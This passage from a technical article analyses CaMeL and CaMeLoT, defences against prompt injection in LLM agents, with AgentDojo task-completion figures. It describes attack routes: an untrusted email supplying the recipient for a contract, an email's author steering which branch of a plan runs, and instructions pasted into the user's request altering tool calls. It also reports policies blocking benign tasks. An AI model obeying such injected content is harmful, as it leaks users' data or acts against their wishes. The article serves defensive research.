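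Policies can also be too loose for this case. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for describing agents, shows that changing data labelled untrusted cannot affect any value that passes a test for being trusted. In its CaMeL example, however, the email policy tests only the subject and the body, so it accepts a recipient taken from an untrusted email. Under this policy, the attacker would receive the contract.

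The record of who may read the contract offers a better solution. If it includes Bob's real address, a policy can allow that address and deny all others, but someone must have created the record beforehand.

### The cost in completed tasks

Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks without attacks. They compared it with their extension, CaMeLoT, which checks the plan against a set of rules before any tool runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, wrote the plans.

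| Group of tasks | Tasks | Completed with CaMeL | Blocked by both systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack (workplace chat) | 21 | 6 | 6 |
| Banking | 16 | 6 | 6 |
| Travel | 20 | 9 | 0 |
| Workspace | 40 | 28 | 5 |
| Total | 97 | 49 | 17 |

CaMeL completed about half of the tasks. Another 22 failed under both systems because the plan did not do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably reduce these failures. The policies themselves blocked 17 tasks, although none involved an attacker. The experiment did not include an undefended agent, so it does not show how many of the 48 incomplete tasks would have succeeded without CaMeL.

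Tests of related policies give a rough idea of how many fewer tasks an agent completes under such checks. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an agent completed 83.7% of AgentDojo tasks with only AgentDojo's built-in defence, in which a model chooses the permitted tools from the user's request. It completed 62.5% under a policy that tracks where data came from, and 33.2% under one that tracks the trustworthiness and confidentiality of all information. Under attack, completion with only the built-in defence fell to 72.5%, while the other two figures barely changed, at 63.8% and 34.4%.

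CaMeLoT can reduce wasted work by rejecting a bad plan before the agent calls any tools. It could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies this way. Most of the others depend on facts that are known only while the plan is running, such as who can currently read a shared file.

### What CaMeL leaves unprotected

CaMeL's protection does not extend beyond tool calls. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a false claim, no policy on tool calls can prevent the claim from appearing in the summary, and the user may act on it.

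An attacker may also be able to choose between actions already in the plan. For example, a user might ask a model to read an email and add a meeting to the calendar if the email names a time, or otherwise save a note. The plan has a branch for each case, and the email's author decides which one runs. This is harmless for a calendar, but the same structure could let the email's author decide whether a refund is approved.

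Some requests cannot be planned in advance. For example, a user might ask an agent to work through the to-do list in their manager's latest email. The privileged model cannot write the steps without reading the email, and letting it read the email would remove the guarantee. This limit is awkward because people often want agents for tasks whose steps are not yet known.

CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time, so it is difficult to write rules about a whole task. A security team might require that an agent get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, and that it eventually close every incident it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven unsafe plans that each broke one such rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one, although the researchers had deliberately chosen rules that CaMeL was not designed to enforce.

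Finally, CaMeL treats the user's request and the output of some tools as trusted. If a user copies a paragraph from a stranger's email into the request, the privileged model reads it while writing the plan, and an instruction in that paragraph can change which tools the agent calls. Like safe encoding, CaMeL protects only against text that the application has identified as untrusted.
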